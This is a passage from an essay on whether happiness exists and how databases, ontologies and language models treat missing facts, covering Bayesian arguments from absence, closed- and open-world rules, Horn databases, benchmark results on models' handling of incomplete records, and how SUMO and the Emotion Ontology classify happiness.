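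A failed search can also make one version of a hypothesis more likely while making the hypothesis as a whole less likely. Suppose someone gives equal probability to three possibilities about an office: nobody in it is happy, somebody is happy and smiles, or somebody is happy and hides it. She watches for a week and sees no smiles. The smiling version drops to zero, and the other two rise from 33% to 50% each. Hidden happiness is now more likely, but the probability that somebody is happy has fallen from 67% to 50%. This may be why people who believe in something elusive can feel confirmed by a failed search, when they should be less sure that it exists.

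### The neutrino and N-rays

In 1930 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli proposed a new particle, later called the neutrino, to account for energy that seemed to go missing when certain atomic nuclei decayed. Nobody detected one for more than two decades. That failure was hardly evidence against the particle, because physicists had worked out how easily it would escape detection. R. G. Arns, in his history of the neutrino's detection, explains that the force involved is so weak that neutrinos were predicted to have almost no chance of reacting with matter. Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated that the effective target area for such a reaction was less than 10⁻⁴⁴ square centimetres. With the instruments of the 1930s, physicists would have recorded no neutrinos whether or not there were any.

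The probability that a real thing escapes detection depends on the instrument as well as the thing, and it can change. In 1934, Bethe and Peierls said that the only way to observe a neutrino was to capture it in a nucleus, as Bethe recalled in an interview for Web of Stories. This became practical after the war, when engineers built powerful reactors that emit huge numbers of neutrinos. Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan used a reactor to detect the particle, in 1956 according to the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation. Their apparatus should have recorded a small but steady number of reactions if neutrinos existed, so finding none would have been serious evidence against the neutrino, unlike the earlier failures to detect it.

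The failure of many physicists to detect N-rays was evidence against them. The French physicist René Blondlot announced N-rays in 1903 as a new kind of radiation. Observers looked for them by watching for a faint glow to brighten in a dark room. The Skeptic's *The Blondlot Bombshell* recounts that scientists published more and more papers on N-rays during 1904, while many leading physicists outside France tried Blondlot's experiments and saw nothing. If the rays were as easy to see as those papers implied, these physicists should have seen them too.

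Blondlot's own successes still needed explaining. The American Physical Society's *September 1904* describes how the physicist Robert Wood visited his laboratory and, in the dark, secretly removed the prism that the experiment depended on. Blondlot went on reporting the same pattern. His reports were evidently about as likely without a working apparatus as with one, so their likelihood ratio was about 1 and they provided almost no evidence for N-rays. Skeptic magazine's conclusion that Wood's trick proved N-rays didn't exist seems a little strong, since an unreliable observer may be looking for something real. The evidence against the rays themselves came from the failures to detect them elsewhere.

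Some of Blondlot's supporters replied that the doubters' eyes were not sensitive enough. In Bayesian terms, they were raising the probability that N-rays would escape detection even if they existed. Physicists did the same for the neutrino, but they had calculated that probability in advance, from a theory that also implied what sort of experiment would succeed. Blondlot's supporters raised theirs after others had failed to see the rays, and they didn't offer those people a better way to look.

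No theory of happiness lets us calculate how often a questionnaire would fail to detect it. Geologists have a similar problem with old rocks. Robert Stern thinks that the Earth's plates moved relatively little between about 1.6 and 1 billion years ago, because certain rocks that form when plates collide are missing from that period. The rocks could have formed and then eroded away, but Stern answers that traces of moving plates survive from before and after that period, so they should have survived from the middle too. A critic can reply that something unusual may have destroyed the rocks of that period alone.

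Psychologists can estimate an escape probability in much the same way, by trying an instrument on cases that are hardly in doubt. If a questionnaire can't distinguish recently bereaved people from people who have just had good news from a hospital, it would probably miss subtler differences too, so its failure to find any among a firm's clerks is very weak evidence that there are none. Such a failure is stronger evidence when the questionnaire separates the obvious cases well. As with Stern's argument, a critic could object that a questionnaire that detects grief might still miss mild contentment.

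### When a modeller leaves something out

If an engineer leaves happiness out of an ontology, Bayes' rule counts that as evidence that happiness does not exist only to the extent that she would be more likely to leave it out if it did not exist than if it did. The rule applies even though the omission is not the result of a failed search.

An ontology designer might omit happiness because it is irrelevant to the task, because the data would cost too much to collect, because her colleagues can't agree on what it means, or because she believes it isn't real. Irrelevance and cost would lead her to omit happiness even if it were obviously real. Disagreement about what a term means may be weak evidence that it doesn't refer to anything, but someone who already knows about the disagreement learns nothing more from the omission.

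Leaving happiness out of an ontology is evidence that happiness doesn't exist only if the designer left it out because she believes it is unreal, and only to the extent that she is reliable about such matters. Suppose she leaves out exactly the things she believes are unreal, and she is right about whether something exists 60% of the time. Her omission then lowers the probability that happiness exists from 50% to 40%. If she is right only half the time, the probability stays at 50%. Skill in data modelling doesn't seem a good reason to trust someone's views about which mental states exist.

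Historians face the same problem when they ask what follows from an author's failure to mention an event. Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, applies three questions from the philosopher Timothy McGrew. If the event had happened, would the author have noticed it? If so, would he have recorded it? And would the record have survived? Multiplying the three probabilities gives a rough estimate of how likely a surviving mention would be. If each is 90%, the author's silence lowers the probability of the event from 50% to about 21%. If each is 67%, it falls only to about 41%, even though the answer to each question is still "probably".

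For an ontology, the question that usually matters most is whether the modeller would have recorded the thing if it existed. A payroll modeller has certainly noticed that people talk about being happy, and her file survives, but she might include happiness in a payroll system only 2% of the time even if it exists. Leaving it out then lowers the probability that happiness exists from 50% to no lower than 49.5%. A program that treats every missing fact as false in effect uses an escape probability of zero, meaning no chance that something real is missing from the file.

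Second-hand omissions are even weaker evidence. Milstead's main example is the Victorian critic Walter Cassels, who argued that the early bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, since the church historian Eusebius never says he did. This argument requires that both men noticed, that both recorded what they noticed, and that both records survived. If each of these six conditions has a probability of 60%, the silence barely changes the starting probability. Similarly, when a firm copies its data model from a vendor's template, the lack of a Happiness category depends on what the vendor noticed and chose to record, and then on what the firm kept.

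People seem to consider who is silent and why. Young and colleagues told 325 British participants about a politician who ignored a question about the effects of tax reforms. When the politician had a motive to say the reforms had worked, participants took the silence as a sign that they hadn't. They drew this conclusion more strongly when the politician was the finance minister than when it was a junior member with no role in finance. They also drew it more strongly when the question came in Parliament, where participants knew lying was illegal, than when a journalist asked it in the street.

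A company that sells staff-wellbeing software would want to claim that its product measures happiness. If it leaves that claim out of a document that regulators will check, buyers may well suspect that the product can't do it. But they would have learned nothing about whether their staff are happy.

### Reports of one's own happiness

Comparing happiness with the neutrino assumes that scientists proposed happiness and then went looking for it. Many people would object that Ana needs no theory to notice that she is enjoying lunch with a friend, and that she can say so. On this view, 50% is far too low a starting probability that happiness exists. Someone who starts at 99% would still be 83% confident after a test failed to detect it, even if the test would miss a real thing only 5% of the time.

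Blondlot also reported what he noticed, but he was wrong about the rays. Wood's trick cast doubt on whether radiation was making the glow brighter, but not on whether it looked brighter to Blondlot. If happiness is a feeling, then Ana's report that she feels happy is like Blondlot's report that the glow looked brighter, and she is in a much better position to make it than he was to announce a new kind of radiation.

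This objection defends feelings better than it defends amounts of feeling. The podcast host Aaron, in a debate about whether enough happiness could make up for any amount of suffering, describes going hungry for about five days on a backpacking trip. He deliberately put into words how bad it was, because he knew he couldn't normally appreciate it and didn't want to forget. He admits that his introspection about why he holds his views may not be very reliable, but he never doubts that he suffered. He does question whether suffering and pleasure come in amounts that fit on a number line, and he suggests that the lack of evidence for such amounts may be evidence against them, though not proof. The objection also does little to defend well-being, since Ana can't tell whether her life is going well just by noticing how she feels.

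An eliminativist about happiness thinks that an accurate account of the mind would have no place for it. An eliminativist can accept that Ana is sincere and feels something, but reply that reports like hers may not all describe the same kind of state. Ana may call herself happy when she is calm, Ben when he is excited, and a colleague when she has stopped worrying about money. Similarly, mineralogists discovered in the nineteenth century that the word "jade" covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so the jade carvings were real but were not all made of the same mineral.

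Whether "happiness", like "jade", names more than one kind of thing is partly an empirical question. If it names one kind of state, different signs of that state should tend to rise and fall together. If researchers looked for that pattern and didn't find it, their failure would be evidence against a single kind, to the extent that their instruments could have detected the pattern.

The reply, like the different senses of "happiness", is a reason to split the category rather than delete it, because Ana's calm and Ben's excitement can be recorded whatever the word covers.

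## How logic treats what a model leaves out

A person can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to conclude from a gap in a record. Most database programs instead apply one fixed rule to every gap. The people who set up the program chose that rule, sometimes without realising it. Two programs with the same data about Ana can therefore give different answers when someone asks whether she is happy.

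### Three rules for missing facts

An airline's database lists every flight and the cities it connects. If it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, a clerk will conclude that the flight doesn't connect them. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) uses this example to explain why engineers like to treat missing facts as false. Otherwise, the airline would have to list every pair of cities that each flight doesn't connect, and true negative statements usually far outnumber true positive ones.

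The three common rules differ in what the program adds to its data before it answers. Let K be the stored facts and axioms. A plain statement here applies a single predicate (a word for a property or relation) to named things, such as `happy(Ana)`.

```
Open world:          add nothing
Closed world:        add ¬p for every plain statement p that K does not imply
Local closed world:  add ¬p for every such p, but only if the designers
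                     have declared its predicate complete
```

The program then answers "yes" if a statement follows from the enlarged K, "no" if its negation follows, and "unknown" if neither does.

The open-world rule is ordinary logic, but it can produce odd results. In another of Reiter's examples, a school's database lists which teachers teach which students, and someone asks which teachers do not teach student B. Under the open-world rule the answer is an empty list, because the database contains no negative statements. Most people would expect the names of all the teachers who have no entry for B. The closed-world rule gives them that list, but Reiter warns that it assumes complete knowledge of the subject. If the school doesn't know whether a teacher teaches a particular student, it can't use the rule safely.

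Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, define the closed-world and open-world assumptions by comparing an actual knowledge base with an ideal one that contains every true statement about some subject. Under the closed-world assumption, any statement missing from the actual knowledge base is also missing from the ideal one. Under the open-world assumption, it may or may not be. On this definition, the closed-world assumption is a claim that the records are complete, which can be false.

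*A Knowledge Engineering Primer* (Ławrynowicz, 2024) shows what can happen when the closed-world assumption is false. A small table lists foods with their known allergens, such as gluten for wheat flour, soya for soy sauce and milk for cream. The closed-world rule treats any allergen missing from the table as absent from the food. A search for gluten-free products therefore returns soy sauce and cream, although either may contain gluten that nobody has entered yet. A person with coeliac disease who relied on the results could become ill.

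Razniewski and colleagues consider both rules too extreme. If a knowledge base stores only positive facts, as most large ones do, a program that follows the open-world rule can never answer "no", even when someone asks whether Marie Curie was an Australian citizen. A program that follows the closed-world rule answers "no" far too often. They recommend intermediate rules, such as the local closed-world rule, that treat some parts of the data as complete and others as open.

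### Is Ana happy?

Suppose a firm's knowledge base contains three facts about Ana:

```
Person(Ana)
holds(Ana, post17)
income(Ana, 38000)
```

The vocabulary also includes the predicate `happy`, but nobody has ever used it. (To keep the formulas short, `happy` describes people here instead of naming a category of feelings.) "Is Ana happy?" then gets these answers:

| Rule | What the program adds about Ana's happiness | Answer |
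|---|---|---|
| Open world | Nothing | Unknown |
| Closed world | `¬happy(Ana)` | No |
| Local closed world, with only `holds` and `income` complete | Nothing | Unknown |
| Local closed world, with `happy` complete as well | `¬happy(Ana)` | No |

The "no" under the closed-world rule gives the firm no information about Ana, because the database contains nothing about how anyone feels and the program would give the same answer for everyone on the payroll. The answer also depends on the modeller's choice of word. If she had called the predicate `unhappy`, the program would have concluded that Ana is not unhappy. A welfare officer would get a list of the entire staff by searching the first database for everyone who isn't happy, or the second for everyone who isn't unhappy.

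Users may not notice which rule a program follows. Reiter proved that, as long as the closed-world rule causes no contradiction, simple positive questions have the same answers under the open-world and closed-world rules. If a model records nothing about happiness, "Who is happy?" produces an empty list under both. The answers differ only for negative questions, such as "Who is not happy?", which produces an empty list under the open-world rule and a list of everybody under the closed-world rule. So an empty list of happy employees doesn't show a manager whether the program treats his staff as unhappy or leaves the question open.

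The local closed-world rule with `happy` left open seems the best of the three for this firm. The payroll office knows about every job it pays for, so it can safely conclude that Ana has no second post there. It doesn't know how she feels, so the program should return "unknown" for `happy`.

Someone has to decide which predicates are complete, but the decision can be automated. Under what Razniewski and colleagues call the partial completeness assumption, if a record gives at least one value for a property, the program treats the values given as all there are. If the record gives none, the program draws no conclusion. They report that the assumption often holds in practice. It works very well for birthplaces, since nobody has two, but it would work badly for moods. If a colleague recorded on Tuesday that Ana was calm, the program would infer that she wasn't cheerful, although people are often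 both.

### When the closed world contradicts itself

A wrong "no" is at least a consistent answer. But some reasonable axioms make the closed-world rule contradict itself. Suppose the modeller adds `unhappy` to the vocabulary as a separate predicate, along with the axiom that everyone is either happy or unhappy:

```
∀x ( Person(x) → ( happy(x) ∨ unhappy(x) ) )
```

Nobody has recorded which of the two Ana is. Under the closed-world rule, the program now has these three statements:

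```
1. happy(Ana) ∨ unhappy(Ana)    follows from the axiom
2. ¬happy(Ana)                  added, since K does not imply happy(Ana)
3. ¬unhappy(Ana)                added, since K does not imply unhappy(Ana)
```

The program's statements can't all be true, because they include the claim that one of two possibilities holds and the denial of both. In standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, so the same database would also imply claims unrelated to happiness, such as that Ana has no job.

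The problem arises only if `unhappy` is a separate predicate. If "unhappy" were an abbreviation for "not happy", the axiom would be true of everyone by logic alone, and the program would conclude that Ana is unhappy, which is consistent but has no basis. One could also reject the axiom, since a person who is asleep or indifferent may be neither happy nor unhappy. Without it, the program concludes that Ana is neither, which is also consistent but has no basis.

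Under the open-world rule the axiom is harmless, because the program can infer that Ana is happy or unhappy without inferring which. Reiter gives the example of four people who are each in one of two cities, with a database that locates only two of them. The best answer for each of the others is "in one city or the other". He proved that the closed-world rule never produces an either/or answer of this kind, because it leaves no fact undecided.

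The local closed-world rule avoids the contradiction if the designers declare at most one of the two predicates complete, but then it can produce something stranger. Imagine that a firm treats its complaints file as a complete record of unhappiness, and Ana has never complained:

```
happy(Ana) ∨ unhappy(Ana)    follows from the axiom
¬unhappy(Ana)                added, since unhappy is complete and K does not imply it
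happy(Ana)                   follows
```

The program now answers "yes, Ana is happy", although nobody has entered anything about her feelings. If the firm had instead declared `happy` complete, the program would have concluded from the same missing information that she is unhappy. Both conclusions follow logically from the firm's declarations, but it is a mistake to declare that a complaints file, or any other file, covers everyone's feelings.

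Reiter identified a large class of databases in which the closed-world rule never causes a contradiction. Logicians call them Horn databases, after Alfred Horn. In a Horn database, every axiom either has the form "if these things hold, then this one thing holds" or forbids some combination of things. For example:

```
Horn:       LongHours(x) → Resigns(x)
Horn:       ¬( happy(x) ∧ unhappy(x) )
Not Horn:   happy(x) ∨ unhappy(x)
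```

An axiom is Horn if, when rewritten as a list of alternatives joined by "or", it has at most one positive alternative. Reiter proved that a consistent Horn database remains consistent under the closed-world rule, which treats everything the program can't derive as false. This is roughly because Horn axioms never force a choice between two positive statements, so no axiom will require any of the statements treated as false to be true.

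It's easy to write a theory outside this class by accident. The toy theory about resignations included the rule that anyone who is not happy resigns. In standard logic, this is equivalent to "everyone is happy or resigns", which has two positive alternatives, although the original wording contains no "or". If a firm had recorded neither alternative for Ana, the closed-world rule would again produce a contradiction.

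If a database is Horn, the closed-world rule won't introduce contradictions. Some databases that aren't Horn also avoid them, and Reiter knew of no exact description of all the databases that do. Being Horn doesn't guarantee that the answers are true. The firm's original three facts form a Horn database, and the closed-world rule still implies, without contradiction, that Ana is not happy.

Reiter also showed that purely negative axioms don't affect the answers a consistent Horn database gives under the closed-world rule. If such a database has no entries for `happy`, a firm could add or delete the sentence "nobody is happy" without changing the answer to any query. Someone who can only query the database therefore can't tell a denial from a missing fact. Under the open-world rule they can, because the denial changes the answer from "unknown" to "no".

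Programmers disagree about which rule to use on the web. OWL, the standard web language for ontologies, follows the open-world rule, while people often describe SHACL, a newer language for checking data, as closed-world. Doing and Wisnesky (2024), in *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web*, argue that Reiter settled this dispute in 1977, because engineers can pick either rule and convert one kind of question into the other. They recommend a Horn-type language, partly because it removes the risk of contradiction. In such a language, a modeller can no longer write that everyone is either happy or unhappy, and they accept that such statements may be worth having in a single, maintained database.

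They also suggest a simpler approach, which is to state the limits of the data in the question. One can ask whether a particular timetable lists a flight to Belgium, instead of whether any such flight exists. Similarly, "Did anyone who answered the March survey say they were happy?" has a definite answer under any of the rules, as long as the firm kept all the replies. A "no" would then clearly be about the survey.

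### When the word is missing

If the modeller deletes the word `happy` itself, nobody can ask the program whether Ana is happy, so even an open-world program can't answer "unknown".

A closed-world program adds negations only for predicates in its vocabulary, so it doesn't add `¬happy(Ana)` if `happy` has been left out. This gives those who would exclude happiness a better argument than most of the philosophical ones. If a firm must use a closed-world system and knows that nobody will ever fill in the happiness field, leaving the field out is the more cautious choice. The program would conclude from an empty field that none of the staff are happy, whereas it would conclude nothing about their happiness if the field didn't exist.

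Leaving a term out of an ontology is cautious only if users understand the results they see, which depend on the software. In SQL, the usual language for business databases, a query that mentions a nonexistent column produces an error message. In SPARQL, a language for querying web data, the program looks for entries that match a pattern. No entry matches a term that nobody has used, so the user normally gets an empty list, just as she would if the term were in the vocabulary but had no entries. A reporting tool may then count the entries and print "Happy employees: 0". A manager can't tell from that figure that the database had no way to record whether employees were happy.

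Patidar, Faldu and colleagues (2022), in *Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?*, tested whether programs that turn English questions into database queries can tell a missing fact from a missing category or relation. They took a large set of answerable questions and deleted parts of the knowledge base until a third of the questions had no answer. The correct response was a valid query with no result if they had deleted only a fact, such as where a certain researcher works, and that no query was possible if they had deleted a category or relation.

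The programs often reached "no answer" for the wrong reason. When trained only on answerable questions, one program, TIARA, scored 57.7 out of 100 for its final answers to questions about a deleted category, but 0 for recognising that no query was possible. Presumably it built a query from whatever related words remained, and the query found nothing. TIARA did much better after training on unanswerable questions, scoring 86.8 for its answers and 52.3 for its queries across all kinds of deletion. These programs are several years old and modern ones may do much better, but the test shows why "no results" is ambiguous. If someone asks such a program about Ana's happiness, it could search for her job satisfaction score instead, find nothing, and return an empty answer without revealing the substitution.

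### Whether a record of happiness could be complete

The closed-world and local closed-world rules both depend on the idea of a complete record. Razniewski and colleagues call a record complete for a given question if the actual knowledge base gives the same results as the ideal one. When a record is incomplete, they measure what share of the facts it contains. If Marie Curie won 37 awards and a knowledge base lists two, it has about 5.4% of her awards.

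The survey calls the ideal knowledge base "not an easy concept". The concept works for siblings and places of birth, but not for hobbies. Albert Einstein played the violin as a hobby, but it is unclear whether going for walks and eating chocolate were also hobbies of his. If there is no definite number of hobbies he had, there is no definite complete list of them, and it makes no sense to ask what fraction of them a database has. The survey proposes replacing the vague relation with a sharper one, such as hobbies that people pursue in a registered association, but then Einstein's violin playing at home would no longer count.

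Happiness, like hobbies, seems to lack a clear boundary. Some people are clearly happy and others clearly aren't, but many are fairly content, or content about some things, and the ordinary meaning of "happy" doesn't settle whether they belong on the list. It also leaves open whether the question is about this minute or this year. If happiness does lack a clear boundary, nobody could correctly declare `happy` complete, however much data they had, and the closed-world rule would be unsuitable for it in principle. The open-world rule has a smaller problem, which is that "unknown" suggests there is a fact to find out, and for a borderline person there may not be one.

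This problem comes from vagueness, not difficulty of measurement. A medieval peasant had a birthday even if nobody ever discovers it, so an ideal knowledge base would contain it. If happiness were definite but hard to measure, the ideal knowledge base would also contain everyone's happiness, and the firm's record would be missing most of it. Conversely, whether someone counts as tall is vague even though height is easy to measure.

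Vagueness also isn't a reason to delete a term. Einstein played the violin as a hobby, and that is worth recording whether or not a full list of his hobbies makes sense. Similarly, a record that Ana was happy on the day her daughter was born can be true even if no list of happy people could be complete. Vagueness does rule out drawing conclusions from a missing entry.

A modeller who needs completeness can use a more precise predicate, as the survey does with hobbies, such as "answered seven or more in the March survey". If 40 people work at the firm and 31 replied, she knows she has 77.5% of the possible answers. But this figure covers only answers, and the people who didn't reply may well differ in mood from those who did.

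She could also record a level of happiness for each person rather than a yes or no. Razniewski and colleagues describe "obligatory attributes", which everything of a certain kind must have. Everyone has a date of birth, so a person's record without one must be incomplete. If everyone also has some level of happiness, then an empty field for it would prove that the firm is missing information, whereas a closed-world program would treat the record as complete. This depends on whether happiness comes in levels at all, but it shows that the same blank can count as a "no" or as a known gap depending on how the modeller sets up the field.

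### Language models and missing facts

People increasingly use language models to read records. Unlike a database program, a language model has no built-in rule for interpreting missing facts, so someone has to supply one or the model has to infer whether a record is complete.

In *ClosureBench*, Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026) tested whether models follow a rule they are given. They wrote 320 short scenarios and presented each under the open-world, closed-world and local closed-world rules, for a total of 960 questions. In one scenario, a service may go live if it has passed its unit tests and has approval. The record shows that it passed the tests but doesn't mention approval. The claim that it may go live is therefore unknown under the open-world rule and false under the closed-world rule. Under the local rule, the answer depends on whether the prompt lists "may go live" as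 complete.

In 128 of the scenarios the answer is the same under every rule, because the record either implies the statement or explicitly denies it. In the other 192 the rule changes the answer. The researchers counted a model as correct on one of these only if it got all three versions right. Under this scoring, a model that always treats missing facts the same way would get none of the 192 scenarios right, though it would still answer 70% of all the questions correctly.

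The table shows percentages averaged over three runs. The two middle columns cover the local closed-world rule, and the last column comes from a version in which models had to choose an action.

| Model | All questions correct | Correct where the rule changes the answer | Correct when the answer was "false" because the predicate was complete | Correct when the answer was "unknown" because it was open | Asked for more information when it should have refused |
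|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2 | 18.2 | 4.5 | 52.4 | 45.6 |
| Mistral Small | 80.4 | 27.6 | 31.6 | 31.3 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3 | 68.8 | 49.7 | 100 | 21.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 100 | 21.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6 | 78.5 | 57.0 | 100 | 23.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 100 | 0 |

The most common error was to be too cautious and answer "unknown" when the prompt had declared a predicate complete and the correct answer was "false". Both DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium often made this error, though they always answered "unknown" correctly when a predicate was open. Mistral Small and Llama 4 Scout made it too, and they also sometimes made the opposite error, treating a missing fact as false when the predicate was open. Llama 4 Scout's overall score of 71.2% is hardly better than the 70% a model could get by ignoring the rule.

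The models made similar errors when they had to approve a request if the statement was true, refuse it if it was false, and ask for more information if it was unknown. Five of the six models asked for information in more than a fifth of the cases where the record already justified a refusal. In another version, models had to combine a complete source with a partial one. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly treated absence from the partial source as conclusive in about 30% of the relevant cases, although it had not made that error in the basic test. In a third version, the rule changed during a conversation. When the list of complete predicates was shortened but still included the relevant predicate, Llama 4 Scout went back to answering "unknown" 97% of the time.

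For happiness, the cautious error seems much less serious. An assistant that asks Ana how she feels when it didn't need to wastes a minute of her time, but one that concludes from an empty field that she is fine, or that she isn't, may then make baseless decisions about her.

These results probably don't describe the best current systems. The six models don't include the strongest closed ones, such as those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score shows that a language model can do the task. The scenarios came from templates, in fields such as software deployment and library services, and none was about feelings. Most importantly, the prompt always stated the rule and listed the complete predicates.

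Models make different errors when they have to judge for themselves whether a list is complete. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) asked models, for example, whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title, and gave them a list of titles, none of which contained the phrase. The right answer was "no" if the list was the official index of the whole conference. It was "unknown" if the list was the top 20 results of a search or an index of the main track only, even though the titles were the same.

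Language models from three families often answered "no" when they should have answered "unknown", especially when the text only implied that a list was incomplete. Changing the prompt mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. When the models had to write down what the evidence covered, many of the errors first appeared in that description, so the models seem to have misjudged the evidence before drawing any conclusion from it. They made the same mistake with real conference proceedings and drug labels, though to a degree that varied with the model, the prompt and the source.

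Personnel files rarely state whether they cover how people felt. An assistant that reads Ana's file and finds no mention of her being happy is therefore in much the same position as the models in this second study, whose typical mistake was to answer "no".

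## What existing ontologies do with happiness

Several well-known ontologies include happiness, but their entries don't specify any way to measure it. They differ in how they classify happiness, which affects what a program can infer from a record that Ana is happy.

### Happiness as an attribute

SUMO, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, covers general concepts that many fields share, and its maintainers describe it as the largest formal public ontology. It includes the term Happiness, defined as "the state of being happy, experiencing pleasure, joy or contentment". According to a note, the term covers both active enjoyment and merely being free from anxiety or fear.

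In the five-line example, Happiness is a category and Ana's happiness on Tuesday is an instance of it. In SUMO, happiness is a single attribute that many people can have, just as many wagons can be red. Joy is a narrower attribute beneath it, as Sigma KEE's *Joy*, a page from the software for browsing SUMO, shows. The rule that lets a program use this link appears in the Public Domain Knowledge Bank's *SMINK011* (2004), a copy of an older version:

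```
(subAttribute Joy Happiness)    whoever has Joy also has Happiness
(property Ana Joy)              a clerk records this
(property Ana Happiness)        the program infers this
```

The same copy lets a modeller declare two attributes contrary, so that nothing can have both. If happiness and sadness were declared contrary, the program would infer from Ana's joy that she isn't sad. That inference would be wrong if she were seeing her daughter off to university and felt both.

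A reasoning program can't use the English definitions. For example, SUMO defines joy as an emotion that arises when people make progress towards important goals, especially when the progress is better than expected. If Ana gets a promotion a year early, a human reader would expect her to feel joy, but the program can't infer that from the definition.

SUMO also classifies happiness as abstract. SUMO's *EmotionalState* (2001) classifies emotional states as attributes and attributes as abstract. An axiom on that page makes something abstract exactly when there is no point at which it is located or exists. The axiom applies to the attribute that happy people share, not to the fact that Ana has it, so Ana can still be happy on a particular day. SUMO's *Glossary* compares the existence of abstract things to that of sets and relations. SUMO's *EmotionalState comparison table* separates psychological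 properties from quantities, so happiness in SUMO isn't an amount of anything. SUMO's builders therefore included happiness even though they regarded it as abstract and not as a quantity.

### Happiness as a process

The Emotion Ontology is a more specialised model of emotions, moods and feelings. According to Ontobee's *Emotion Ontology*, researchers at the Swiss Centre for Affective Sciences and the University at Buffalo developed it on top of Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), a small set of very general categories. Wright, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Emotion Ontology*, treat happiness as a process, something that happens over a period of time. Its main rules amount to this:

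```
Every case of happiness is an emotion process with positive valence.
Every emotion process has an organism as its agent, and its parts include
   an appraisal, a bodily process, some behaviour and a feeling.
```

If a clerk records an episode of Ana's happiness, a program can infer that the episode included a feeling and an appraisal, which is a judgement of how something matters to oneself. The program can also infer that the episode was a positive emotion, because the ontology defines a positive emotion as any emotion process with positive valence, meaning one that feels good.

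The rule about behaviour is very hard to break, even for people who hide their happiness, because the ontology's list of emotional behaviours includes staying still, not speaking and keeping a neutral expression. A program can't infer happiness from a smile alone, but it can from a "canonical happy facial expression", because the ontology makes every such expression part of some happiness. A clerk who applied that label to a posed photograph would therefore produce a false record. UMass Medical School's *Smiling* reproduces a medical thesaurus's more cautious definition, in which a smile "may denote" pleasure. Finding out whether emotions have reliable bodily signs requires measurement.

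Wright and colleagues distinguish emotions, which are about something, from moods, which are not. If Ana is pleased about her promotion, she counts as happy, but if she is cheerful about nothing in particular, she is in a cheerful mood, and a search for cases of happiness won't find her. The ontology also has no category for satisfaction with life as a whole. Its "happiness" therefore leaves out much of what people mean by the word.

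### Rules about what makes people happy

Hobbs and Gordon (2011), in *The Deep Lexical Semantics of Emotions*, wanted programs to understand English texts about feelings, so they wrote rules for what causes emotions and what emotions lead people to do. They sorted the vocabulary into 33 groups, from joy to having no emotion, and their theory covers 26 basic emotions. In words, their published rule for happiness is:

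```
If, during a period t1,
    a person has a goal, and
    believes that it will be satisfied during the period t2 that follows t1,
then normally the person is happy during t1, and the belief is the cause.
```

Under Hobbs and Gordon's rule, someone who wants something and believes she will get it is normally happy. If Ana wants the afternoon off and believes she will get it, a program can infer that she is happy this morning. The word "normally" makes the rule defeasible, meaning that better evidence can override it. As exceptions, Hobbs and Gordon note that imagining a lottery win can cheer someone up and that people are sometimes unhappy even though everything is going well. The rule treats Ana's happiness as an object with a time and a cause, so a program can also store why she was happy.

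Their theory also lets a program infer people's behavior from their happiness. People whose goals are being met have evidence that their beliefs work, so they tend to keep those beliefs and act on them more. Sadness makes people less active and more open to changing their minds. Hobbs and Gordon don't define how intense an emotion is, but they add rules that allow some comparisons without numbers. For example, a more noticeable stimulus normally causes a more intense emotion.

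They admit that this is "quite naive" as a real theory of emotions, but consider it reasonable as a theory of what people ordinarily assume. That seems a fair defence for a program that reads novels or complaints, but it would be a poor one for a hospital that used the same rule to conclude that a patient who expects to go home on Friday must be happy.

A modeller can also study the logic of the words "happy" and "sad" without saying what causes the feelings. In *If You're Happy, Then You Know It*, Azimipour and Naumov (2024) give formal meanings to happiness and sadness for people with incomplete information, and prove that neither can be defined in terms of the other. A modeller who wants both words in their system therefore has to introduce each one separately.

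### Process, quality or disposition

A modeller who builds on BFO has to choose what kind of thing happiness is. Beverley and Hurley (2025), in *How Group Lives Go Well*, report that more than 700 open-source projects use BFO, and they explain how it separates qualities, which always show, from dispositions, which may not. Applied to Ana, the main options look like this:

| Kind | Standard example | What Ana's happiness would be | When she falls asleep |
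|---|---|---|---|
| Process | A heartbeat | Her enjoyment of lunch on Tuesday | It has ended |
| Quality | The shape of a cup | Her feeling good at this moment | It has presumably gone |
| Disposition | The solubility of salt | Her tendency to be cheerful and take setbacks lightly | She still has it |

The philosopher Daniel Haybron argues that happiness consists largely in dispositional states. On his view, whether someone is happy depends on their overall emotional condition, which includes good moods and a readiness to fall into them. This fits ordinary speech quite well. A widower can laugh at a joke the week after the funeral without being happy, and a happy woman can be furious in traffic for ten minutes. The view also explains why we can call Ana happy while she is asleep.

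If Haybron is right, the Emotion Ontology's category of happiness covers only episodes in which happiness may show. The ontology has a category for emotional dispositions, but it lists only love and hate there. Someone who accepts his argument could add happiness as a third and link it to the episodes of joy and contentment it produces. SUMO differs even on hate, which Sigma KEE lists as an emotional state, although both ontologies include the same note on the English verb "hate" from an Oxford reference book.

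Whether an ontology treats happiness as a disposition or as a series of episodes affects what counts as evidence for it. Salt is soluble even if it never touches water, and Ana could have a cheerful disposition even if she has no chance to show it during a dreadful month. If an observer saw no cheerfulness that month, that would be weak evidence against the disposition but strong evidence that she had few cheerful episodes.

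Classifying happiness as a disposition also commits the modeller to BFO's rule that a thing can't lose a disposition unless its physical makeup changes. The rule is plausible for a readiness to fall into good moods, but much less so for well-being if well-being consists in getting what one wants. Suppose Ana wants her sister to pass an exam in another country. Whether that wish is satisfied can change without any change in Ana's body, so its satisfaction can't be one of her dispositions. For this reason, Beverley and Hurley seem to be mistaken when they suggest that satisfaction states are plausibly dispositions.

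People who use BFO can still classify pain in incompatible ways. Beverley and Hurley propose to represent pleasure and pain as qualities, whereas the Emotion Ontology classifies pain as a process. Nothing in BFO can be both a quality and a process, so a program that treated the two pain categories as the same would find a contradiction as soon as someone recorded a pain.

### Subtracting levels of well-being

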